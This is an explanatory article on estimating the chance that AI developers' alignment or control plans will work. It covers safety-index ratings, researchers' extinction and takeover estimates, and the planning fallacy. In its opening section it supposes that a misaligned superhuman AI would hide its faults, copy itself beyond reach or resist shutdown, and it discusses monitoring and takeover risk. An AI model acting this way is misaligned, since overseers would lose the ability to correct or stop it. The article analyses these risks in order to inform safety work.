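# Estimating the chance that a plan to align or control superhuman AI will work

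## Why developers are asked for a number

The success probability of an alignment plan is the chance that an AI developer's strategy for managing superhuman AI will work. Superhuman AI outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so people cannot fully check what it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies aim to build it. Some predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person in all areas) within two to five years. As of June 2026, none of these companies had published a success probability for its plan.

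The phrase "alignment plan" covers both alignment and control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Control means keeping the system from doing serious harm even if alignment has failed and nobody has noticed. Engineers do this by restricting what the system can access, monitoring what it does and keeping the ability to shut it down.

Most technologies became safe through failure. After an aircraft crash, for example, investigators find the cracked part, and the next aircraft carries a better one. This may stop working with superhuman AI, because the failed system would be more capable than the people trying to repair it. A system with the wrong goals and enough ability would have reason to hide the fault, copy itself somewhere its developers cannot reach, or resist shutdown, and any of these could prevent the developers from trying again. The July 2026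 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a report card on AI companies, cites "the irreversible nature of potential failures" in explaining why a company with bigger ambitions needs a better strategy.

Some developers see it differently. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of a 2025 statement, OpenAI now expects continuous progress, with lessons from each release, rather than a single transformative moment when AGI arrives. If that is right, many failures will come early, in systems weak enough to fix, and a plan does not have to work the first time. The disagreement is about whether dangerous faults will become visible before a system is strong enough to conceal them.

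### A probability for something that happens once

We can't replay history many times and count how often a plan works, so the chance that it will succeed is a subjective probability, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Bets give this number a definite meaning. Someone whose probability for a plan's success is 0.7 should be indifferent between winning a prize if the plan succeeds and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different subjective probabilities without either making a mistake in arithmetic.

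Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Suppose a test engineer gives each of 50 components an 80 percent chance of passing its trial. If 40 pass, the engineer is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 pass, the actual rate is 60 percent, and a manager who knows this can lower the engineer's next estimate. No single failure proves the engineer wrong, since a component with an 80 percent chance of passing will sometimes fail, so the manager has to look at the whole batch.

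A company with one plan for superhuman AI can test its forecast of whether the plan will work only once, possibly when it is too late to act on the result. Any credibility the forecast has must come from other evidence, such as the forecaster's record on other questions, the fate of similar projects or a worked-out model of how the plan could fail.

### The AI Safety Index

The request for a number developed through an index that the Future of Life Institute has published since December 2024. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on extreme risks from new technologies. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced models. The letter had little effect, according to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025). For the index, the institute's staff collect company documents and survey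 answers, and a panel of outside researchers gives letter grades from A+ to F. One of the six graded domains, existential safety, covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), graded six companies on 42 indicators. One indicator covered control and alignment strategy, but there was no separate indicator for a number. Stuart Russell, a panellist who is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, complained on the index's web page that none of the companies' safety work gave "any kind of quantitative guarantee". Russell would later ask for a very demanding number, but he already doubted that anyone could give such a guarantee for "giant black boxes trained on unimaginably vast quantities of data".

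The second edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) had a separate row for this number, titled "Quantitative safety plan". The edition covered seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese firms Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The institute made the same entry for all seven, saying that the company had presented no alignment or control strategy that included its own quantitative assessment of the likelihood of success. One reviewer for the edition wrote that none of the companies had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping such systems safe and controllable. The institute asked every company to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect".

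The December 2025 edition added Alibaba Cloud, bringing the total to eight companies. The Future of Life Institute kept the heading but now explained it as "quantitative bounds on control/alignment failure risk", and reported finding no public plan of that kind from any of the eight.

This change is bigger than it looks because a bound is harder to justify than an estimate. A company could have satisfied the July wording by writing "we think 60 percent" and showing how it got there. A bound is a claim that the risk is no greater than some amount, and to state one honestly, a company needs an argument that also covers the ways of failing it has not thought of. A company can know too little to give a useful bound and still have an estimate. The new wording also refers to the failure of alignment or control instead of the success of a strategy, which arguably leaves out some ordinary ways for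 a plan to fail, such as a company dropping it halfway when a competitor pulls ahead.

The fourth edition, in July 2026, kept the column's wording and added Mistral to the list. Based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, the Future of Life Institute marked all nine companies as having no public-facing quantitative safety plan. The rating doesn't cover unpublished plans. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk, and other companies may also have internal strategies and numbers.

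The full 2026 report from the Future of Life Institute grades Anthropic and OpenAI D+ on existential safety, Google DeepMind D, and the other six companies F. The institute's web page and two-page summary say that no company exceeds C-. This may seem to conflict with the best mark of D+ on the summary's scorecard, but it is true because D+ is lower than C-. The best grade was also D+ in 2024, and it was D in both 2025 editions. A change of a third of a grade probably means little, because each grade averages a handful of opinions, and two panellists left and one joined between the third and fourth editions.

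The institute behind this report card also campaigns, which may affect how far its assessments can be trusted. It says in its summary that the index aims at "creating reputational pressure". One of the 37 indicators in 2026 records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns. It also reported an objection from Mistral, which thinks the method penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their models for others to modify.

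All of this is a reason to discount the grades, which are judgements, but it matters much less for the empty column. A single published number from any of the nine companies would refute the finding that none exists, and a company that had one would have every reason to point to it. The column doesn't show why no company has published a number. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor strategy, because companies decide what to disclose.

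### One in a hundred million

Russell gave his own figure with the December 2025 edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes him as looking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he said was in line with nuclear reactor requirements. He said that AI chief executives instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and that "they can neither justify nor improve those numbers".

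Russell's standard is a risk per year, while the figures he attributes to the executives have no stated period. This difference doesn't matter much. A risk of one in a hundred million a year adds up to about one in a million over a century, and one in ten is still 100,000 times larger.

Russell's standard, an annual failure rate below one in a hundred million, is also far stricter than a safety record could establish. If a system runs for *n* years without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that its annual failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Meeting the standard this way would take about 300 million failure-free years. The proof Russell wants would have to come from an argument about how the system works and how it could fail. A year earlier, he had said that present-day AI might never support that kind of argument.

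The executives' admissions do not fill the empty column either, because they concern danger in general rather than what any particular plan is expected to achieve. The same is true of most estimates by individual researchers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control, which he calls the Compton constant.

### What companies published instead

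Of the companies in the 2026 edition, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai had published neither a strategy for existential risk nor a safety framework of their own. The others had published a good deal of material, much of which describes probabilities in words rather than numbers.

Research agendas are the most common kind. In a 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment might be. In the pessimistic one, where safety may be unsolvable, the company would try to show that current techniques are insufficient and would push for a halt to AI progress. The statement is close to a forecast, but it doesn't give each scenario a probability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later set a goal that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.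 A reader cannot tell whether "most" means 60 percent or 99 percent, which is a very large difference for a system that might have to be right the first time.

OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to align more capable systems. It disbanded the team responsible for this plan in 2024, after the team's leaders had left. Anyone estimating the plan's chance of success in 2023 would have needed to account for the possibility that the team would be disbanded.

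A second kind of document is the safety framework, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Five of the nine companies had published one by 2026. The thresholds are mostly qualitative. xAI's framework includes some numerical ones, but these determine when the company should act and don't estimate the chance that its action will be enough.

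Earlier frameworks also committed developers to pausing if the safeguards were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped that commitment. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework said the company "would put on hold" further work, the second said a response "may involve" doing so, and the third has no such commitment. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that strong measures by one company alone could be counterproductive. Whatever the merits of that argument, nobody can estimate the chance that one company's plan will succeed without also making assumptions about its competitors.

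Another approach is to layer defences, which OpenAI describes as stacking interventions so that one catches what another misses. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed "many largely-independent lines of defense" that would catch misalignment in testing, so that developers could correct it and try again. Their independence matters because a fault that gets past several layers at once makes the number of layers irrelevant. Bowman thought the work could "almost entirely mitigate" the risk of unwittingly putting misaligned agents in a position to cause severe harm, which suggests a high probability of success. But he also wrote that the approach mostly gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, which is a reason not to expect a bound on the risk. Both remarks concern agents at about the level of human experts, so they don't settle whether the approach would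 work for superhuman systems.

The longest of these documents is a technical report of about 80,000 words from Google DeepMind's safety team, published in April 2025. To defend against misalignment, the team proposes training the model well, then monitoring and restricting it in case the training failed. The team wants developers to justify each deployment with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. But as the Future of Life Institute notes in its summary, the team calls the report "a roadmap rather than a solution" and puts plans for superintelligence outside its scope. The report's list of unsolved problems includes how to measure the strength of a safety case in numbers.

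## What the number measures, and the numbers given so far

People use "the chance that the plan works" for at least four different quantities, so a company that answered the Future of Life Institute's request with "70 percent" could leave readers unsure what has a 70 percent chance. With the same beliefs, the company could truthfully publish 70, 21 or 84 percent, depending on which quantity it meant.

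### Four quantities

*Efficacy* is the chance that the method works if the company carries it out as written and finishes in time. *Follow-through* is the chance that the company carries it out, which includes paying for the work and holding back a model that fails its tests. OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher failed on follow-through one year into a planned four, so nobody learned whether the method would have worked.

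*Readiness* is the chance that researchers finish the method before anyone builds the AI that needs it. The last quantity, a *safe outcome*, is the chance that AI causes no catastrophe for any reason, such as the plan working, alignment turning out to be easy, or governments stopping development.

Researchers often separate efficacy from follow-through without using numbers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." The same article reports Stuart Russell's view that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't deliver it without regulation. That view is consistent with giving a good method high efficacy and low follow-through.

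Readiness depends on when the AI arrives as well as on the research. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a strategy in which the most careful companies stop just short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and use their lead over less careful rivals, which might be two months or six, to do alignment research. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, attributes a similar strategy to Anthropic and expects the company's lead to be less than a month. If that's right, a research programme that needs a year has poor readiness however good its ideas are. The researchers would have very advanced AI to help them, so they might achieve much more in a month than they could today, but nobody has measured how much more.

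### A worked example

Suppose a company puts efficacy at 0.7, follow-through at 0.6 and readiness at 0.5. The plan succeeds only if all three go well, so its success probability is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21,

or about one in five.

This multiplication is correct only if the 0.5 is the chance of finishing in time given that the company sticks to the plan, and the 0.7 is conditional on both. A close race makes a company more likely to drop its plan and also makes the dangerous AI arrive sooner. So if the company has kept to its plan, the race was probably less close, which makes finishing in time more likely too. Someone who estimated the three chances separately and ignored this link would get a product that is too low.

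The 0.7 for efficacy may depend on many assumptions. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* breaks down Google's April 2025 plan into eight conditions, all of which must hold, and adds that the full list is longer. If each of the eight had a 90 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be only 43 percent. Some conditions can be met in more than one way, which makes them more likely to hold. One holds if developers can align the AI that will help with later alignment work, or if misalignment in that AI is easy to spot.

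To get from 0.21 to the chance of a safe outcome, the company also has to ask what happens in the other 79 percent of cases. Write *b* for the chance that things go well anyway when the plan has not succeeded, and assume for simplicity that a successful plan always prevents catastrophe. Then

chance of a safe outcome = 0.21 + 0.79 × *b*.

If alignment is easy, *b* might be 0.8, which makes the chance of a safe outcome 84 percent. If alignment is hard, *b* might be 0.1, which makes it 29 percent. The plan has the same one-in-five chance of success in both cases. Efficacy should also be higher if alignment is easy, but keeping it fixed simplifies the comparison. Compared with having no plan, the plan raises the chance of a safe outcome by about 4 percentage points if alignment is easy and 19 if it is hard. A company could therefore publish a figure of 84 percent for a plan that contributes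 very little.

Many AI researchers talk about "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. In the example, p(doom) is 16 percent if alignment is easy and 71 percent if it is hard. Subtracting p(doom) from one gives the chance of a safe outcome, which can differ from the plan's success probability. With a p(doom) of 16 percent, the chance of a safe outcome is 84 percent, but the plan's success probability is only 21 percent. The difference can also go the other way. If no company is willing to pay for a method with 90 percent efficacy, p(doom) can still be very high.

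### Hard cases

A company might train a powerful model, find in testing that its alignment method has not worked, and shelve the model as planned, without anyone being hurt. Whether the *plan* succeeded depends on its goal. Shelving the model counts as success if the goal was "an aligned model or no model", but as failure if the goal was a useful superhuman system. Under the first goal, a company could score close to 100 percent by never releasing anything.

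*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* discusses this choice of standard, calling it "quite hazy". One demanding standard requires AI systems that people would happily give almost unlimited power. The essay rejects that standard and instead proposes two goals, one of which is to avoid a misaligned AI takeover that is flagrantly contrary to human interests. The shelved model meets that goal but falls far short of the demanding standard. Both are reasonable things to want, but we can infer very little about the chance of achieving one from the chance of achieving the other.

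Success by luck is harder to classify. Suppose a company builds a monitoring system to catch a model that misbehaves, but the model never tries to misbehave. The monitoring worked if "works" means that the result was good, but if it means that the monitoring would have caught a dangerous model, the good result is almost no evidence that it worked.

The second meaning is more useful, and researchers can partly test it. In "model organisms" research, they deliberately produce misaligned models in the laboratory, then check whether their methods detect or correct the problem. These tests give evidence about efficacy whether or not the real model is dangerous, though the laboratory models are so far weaker than the systems the plans are for.

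A plan can also succeed completely and a catastrophe can still follow if another company's AI takes over. A developer that promised only to keep its own systems safe would have kept its promise. That is a reasonable promise for one company to make, but readers who care about survival will also want to know the chance of a safe outcome.

Some plans don't specify a method. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, discussed the current plan in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). By Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. "Carried out as written" means little for a plan like this. Its efficacy is the chance that AI systems of uncertain trustworthiness will find a method nobody has invented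 yet, and that the method will work. Attendees at a February 2026 gathering of AI safety leaders disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a plan or just a prediction.

### Estimates with no stated condition

The estimates given so far, nearly all of them p(doom)s, differ in which catastrophe they cover, what period they cover, and what they assume. Most of the apparent disagreement between them can't be assessed without accounting for these differences.

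The most widely reported estimate from inside a developer came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger on the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

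That last remark means the estimate can't be read as a judgment of a plan. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" also doesn't mean he expects alignment to succeed with a probability of nearly 90 percent, because the remaining probability includes futures in which nobody builds superintelligence within ten years and futures in which AI takes control but leaves people alive.

Hubinger had explained the worry ten months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay posted under the username evhub (2025). It describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" and places the danger in future ones. Hubinger has told Transformer that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Hubinger still considered current risks low in September 2026, according to Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing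 ‘All Humans’*. These arguments are grounds for concern, but they don't show why the number should be 10 percent rather than 3 or 40.

Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Transformer. He has argued that problems become especially likely once AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they then have many more ways to act, including hiding what they do. His estimate is worded too loosely to compare with Hubinger's, since it would also cover a world where a dictator uses obedient AI to hold power forever, even if nobody died.

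Surveys have the advantage that everyone answers the same question. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34.1 percent. The mean is higher because some respondents were very worried, including nine who gave 70 percent or more. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent.

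The question did not mention AI. One respondent said that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. Some did not count a future in which AI is in charge but still respects human values, while another put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. The organisers warned that most people who work on these risks have already decided that the risks are serious. In the comments on the results, one critic guessed that the people invited represent perhaps 30 percent of the field's thinking.

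A broader group of researchers also gives substantial, though lower, numbers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Alexander uses the survey as evidence that AI companies didn't invent the danger to promote their products, and it supports that point well. It is weaker evidence for the figure itself, because people who present machine learning papers aren't necessarily good at forecasting.

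### Estimates that assume a race

In November 2026 Christiano gave two estimates that are easy to confuse. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports the first, from a series of lectures in Toronto. Christiano said that if AI development continues as fast as possible, the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He hoped the real risk was lower, because governments might slow development.

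Christiano gave the second estimate in the interview with Patel. He said that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be significantly more than 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

The two figures are consistent, even though a constant risk of 10 percent a year comes to only 27 percent over three years, and reaching 50 percent takes about 21 percent a year. The 10 percent allows for the possibility that developers slow down, while the 50 percent assumes they don't, and Christiano expects much of the danger to come after the first year. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), the higher figure applies if labs fail to take "proactive steps". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says it applies if they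 press ahead as fast as possible, which is closer to the lecture. The difference matters for scoring plans because a company could take many proactive steps without slowing down.

Christiano's reasons are mainly about how fast AI is advancing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. He also thinks that AI is increasingly automating its own development, and that the companies can't slow down safely because their security is so weak that a rival could steal their models and race ahead. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow.

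These figures allow a rough inference about readiness and efficacy combined. Suppose nearly all of the first year's takeover risk comes from superintelligence. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving, and the risk of takeover on the same assumption is significantly more than 10 percent, then the chance of losing control once it arrives is significantly more than 30 percent. Christiano did not state this number, and it would be lower if less capable systems could also take over.

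A takeover need not kill everyone, so Christiano and Hubinger may disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has guessed that extinction would follow a takeover about a quarter of the time. On that guess, a 50 percent chance of takeover means about a 12 percent chance of extinction, which is close to Hubinger's "more than 10 percent", although the time spans and conditions still differ. The subtitle of Wells's article says that AI "will probably kill most of us", which goes well beyond an even chance of takeover under one condition. Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely single cause can still have a probability well under one half.

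Other estimates in this group give no precise figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, considers loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo expects progress to be too fast, and the systems' work too complex, for people to understand what is happening. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development. Both forecasts assume that a particular response, an international agreement or a halt, never happens, and neither estimates how well that response would work.

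### Estimates closest to a score for a plan

An estimate starts to measure a plan once its author specifies what people will and won't have done. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, came close to specifying this in January 2026. Transformer reports that Dalrymple's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction fell from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Dalrymple's reasons were that current models are better aligned than expected and that using AI systems to help supervise others looks promising.

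Dalrymple assumes no further progress, so the estimate roughly measures how easy alignment is, which is *b* in the worked example. If the figure is right, all future alignment plans together can reduce the chance of extinction by at most 8 percentage points. They might do more to prevent disempowerment, which the estimate doesn't cover.

The figure's accuracy depends on whether evidence from today's models carries over to superhuman ones. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt, who has also found AI supervision methods working better than expected, thinks "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human level. Dalrymple's reasons bear directly on current systems, but the large fall in the estimate also depends on assuming that those systems' good behaviour will last.

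Greenblatt's estimates come closest to scoring plans. In October 2025 he set out Plans A to D, which differ in how much political will there is to deal with the risk. He thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent if there is the will for international coordination and a significant investment in safety work, because risk seems "very elastic to how much people try".

The condition largely fixes follow-through by assuming that governments and companies make the effort. It also improves readiness, because coordination can give people more time to prepare. The 93 percent therefore mostly reflects efficacy, with an unknown amount of luck. This is much more useful than an overall p(doom) to someone choosing between plans, but it can mislead anyone who forgets the condition. For example, if there were a 10 percent chance of that much political will and a 40 percent risk without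 it (both numbers are invented), the overall risk would be 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 40, or about 37 percent. Even a plan this good would lower the risk by only about 3 percentage points.

Greenblatt's most favourable case is also a plan for the world, which no single company can carry out. The only estimate of whether particular methods would work is a remark in Patel's summary of the interview. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than 50 percent chance of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, if they don't all fail for the same reason.

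| Estimate | Catastrophe | Time span | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | To 2100 | None stated | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None; allows for some slowing | About 10% |
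| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | Extinction | Not reported | No further progress on alignment | 5–8%, down from 40–50% |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | Not reported | Political will for coordination and heavy investment in safety | 7% |

The two lowest figures, Dalrymple's and Greenblatt's, are similar but rest on nearly opposite assumptions. Dalrymple estimates 5–8 percent assuming no further progress on alignment, while Greenblatt reaches 7 percent only by assuming a large international effort. Someone who accepted both estimates would conclude that the effort achieves almost nothing, which is very far from Greenblatt's view.

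All of these figures are personal judgements, unlike Max Tegmark's 90 percent for loss of control, which comes from a calculation.

### Why an employee's estimate is not the company's

News reports mention where forecasters work, which can make a personal opinion look like an admission by their employer. But Hubinger wrote "I personally think". Christiano told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen, and Constantin reports that he was not giving the views of the OpenAI board.

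It matters whether an estimate comes from a company or from one of its employees. Whether the company follows through on its plan depends on decisions that executives have not yet made, such as whether to delay a profitable model when a competitor is about to release one. An alignment researcher can only guess at these decisions. Executives can at least state what they intend, and outsiders could hold them to a published estimate. A company can also combine what its security staff, finance department and alignment teams know, while an employee usually sees only part of this.

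Employees' estimates may be franker than their company's. A company that wants customers and investors has good reason to publish a comforting number, and Hubinger's post was hardly comforting to either group. The post is useful evidence that a well-placed expert at a leading developer thinks the danger is serious. But his figure covers everyone's AI, including systems Anthropic doesn't control, so Anthropic could adopt it and still not have published a success probability for its own work. And if Hubinger is right that the company has no plan yet for superintelligence, it has no plan whose chance of success it could estimate, though it could start by estimating the chance of having one in time.

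## The planning fallacy

If a developer published a success probability for its plan, the forecast would come from the people doing the work. Psychologists have studied such forecasts since the 1970s and usually found them too optimistic. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to predict that their own project will go better than similar projects did, even when they know how those projects went.

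Someone whose last four kitchen renovations ran late, and who still expects the fifth to finish on schedule, is committing the planning fallacy. Someone who has never seen a kitchen renovated, and who guesses three weeks for a job that takes six, has only underestimated. *Backward planning*, a study of whether people predict better when they plan from the finish back to the start, also distinguishes the fallacy from simple underestimation.

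Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, describe the fallacy as a mixture of pessimism about projects in general and optimism about the current one. Students in their classroom survey said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected, yet students in their experiments still made optimistic forecasts.

Overconfidence in one's knowledge is a separate error from optimism, and an overconfident estimate can be too high or too low. A builder who was certain that a job would take between ten and eleven months, and finished in eight, was overconfident but not optimistic.

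### The original argument

The term "planning fallacy" comes from Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department that became a journal paper in 1979. They distinguished information about the particular case from information about how similar cases turned out. A forecaster who works through the plan step by step uses what psychologists now call the inside view, and one who asks how long similar projects usually take uses the outside view.

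Kahneman and Tversky argued that the inside view leads to underestimates because a plan can go wrong in many ways, each of them unlikely. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If 20 independent disruptions each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. A planner who considers them one at a time can correctly dismiss each as improbable and still be wrong about the schedule. Adding slack rarely fixes this, because people don't move far enough from their original figure.

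This was mainly an argument. Its evidence was a 1970 study of engineers who underestimated how long power station repairs would take, and the common observation that scientists and writers finish their work late. Most of the experiments came later.

### Forecasts of student work

Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. They asked each student for a best estimate of the submission date, then for the dates if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

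| | Average days from the call | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | – |

On average, students took 64 percent longer than their best estimate. This figure is a little too low because it leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. The forecasts were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

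In a later study, the same three researchers asked students for dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13 percent finished by their 50 percent date, 19 percent by their 75 percent date and 45 percent by their 99 percent date. If the students had been well calibrated, nearly all of them would have met the last date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives these results in *Planning Fallacy*, an essay that has introduced many people in AI safety to the subject.

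Everyday tasks gave similar results. In another of the 1994 studies, students expected to finish a piece of coursework in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They expected to finish a household job, such as fixing a bicycle, in 5.0 days and took 9.2. They were 74 percent sure on average of meeting their coursework forecasts, but only 37 percent did. Telling some of them in advance that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which suggests that they weren't just trying to look good. Most of those with an external deadline met it, but finished later than they had forecast.

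### Why realistic forecasts look like best cases

In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 81 students to describe how an assignment would go in a realistic, best or worst case. The realistic stories contained 0.5 future problems on average, the best-case stories 0.1 and the worst-case stories almost six. The completion dates implied by the realistic and best-case stories did not differ significantly, although independent raters found the realistic stories somewhat less optimistic.

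The students then predicted when they would actually finish. Those who had just described a disaster were as hopeful as everyone else. On average, students predicted they would finish 1.35 days before the deadline, but they finished almost exactly on it. None expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth did.

Yudkowsky writes that reality usually turns out somewhat worse than the worst case. The experiments only partly support this. The theses took a week longer than the average worst-case forecast, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the experiment by Newby-Clark and colleagues, the worst-case dates were later than the actual completion dates. People can imagine a bad enough future when asked, but they leave it out of their forecasts.

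### Explanations

One explanation is that people forecast by imagining how they will complete the task successfully. Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting. About 71 percent of the students' thoughts concerned plans for the work, 3 percent possible problems and 7 percent past experience. Planning in more detail can make forecasts even more optimistic. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people who wrote specific plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. If the same is true of AI developers, a long strategy document is a poor reason for them to feel confident.

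People also discount their own past failures. Students in the 1994 studies blamed one-off causes more for their own late work than for a friend's. A student who blames a broken computer for late work last term sees little reason to expect a delay this term, and explaining each delay this way makes the whole record seem irrelevant. However, the students may have picked occasions that really were exceptional.

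In another of these studies, students predicted when they would finish a computer tutorial. Recalling past assignments beforehand made almost no difference to their forecasts. The optimism disappeared only among students who also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual habits, and describe how that could happen. Their forecasts were not too early on average, but the typical error was just as large because more of them predicted too late.

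Michael Roy and Nicholas Christenfeld have a different explanation, that people misremember how long past tasks took. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told students how long they had really taken on a similar task, and the students' predictions improved. Strictly speaking, someone who misremembers hasn't committed the planning fallacy, since they never had the right information to ignore. Both explanations could be true. Roy's experiments concern the time spent working, while Buehler's mostly concern when the work gets done, which also depends on other commitments and on putting things off. The computer tutorial, for example, took about an hour, but students typically finished it a week later.

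### What observers predict

Buehler and colleagues also asked other students to predict when those doing the tutorial would finish. The students doing it had predicted 5.5 days on average, the observers predicted 8.5, and the actual figure was 6.8. Almost half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2 percent of the students doing the tutorial. But the observers were no more accurate, and they overestimated the time by slightly more than the other students underestimated it.

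Newby-Clark and colleagues found that observers rely heavily on what they read when predicting when someone else will finish a task. Students wrote either a hopeful or a gloomy story about filing their tax returns, then predicted when they would file. Gloomy stories had little effect on the writers' own predictions, however plausible the stories were. Observers who read a hopeful story predicted that the writer would file about 20 days before the deadline, but the writers filed 11 days before. Observers who read a gloomy story predicted 6 days, but the writers filed 13 days before. So an outside reviewer who sees only a developer's own account of its plan may be too optimistic, and one who has just read a vivid story of catastrophe may be too pessimistic.

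### Where the bias shrinks or disappears

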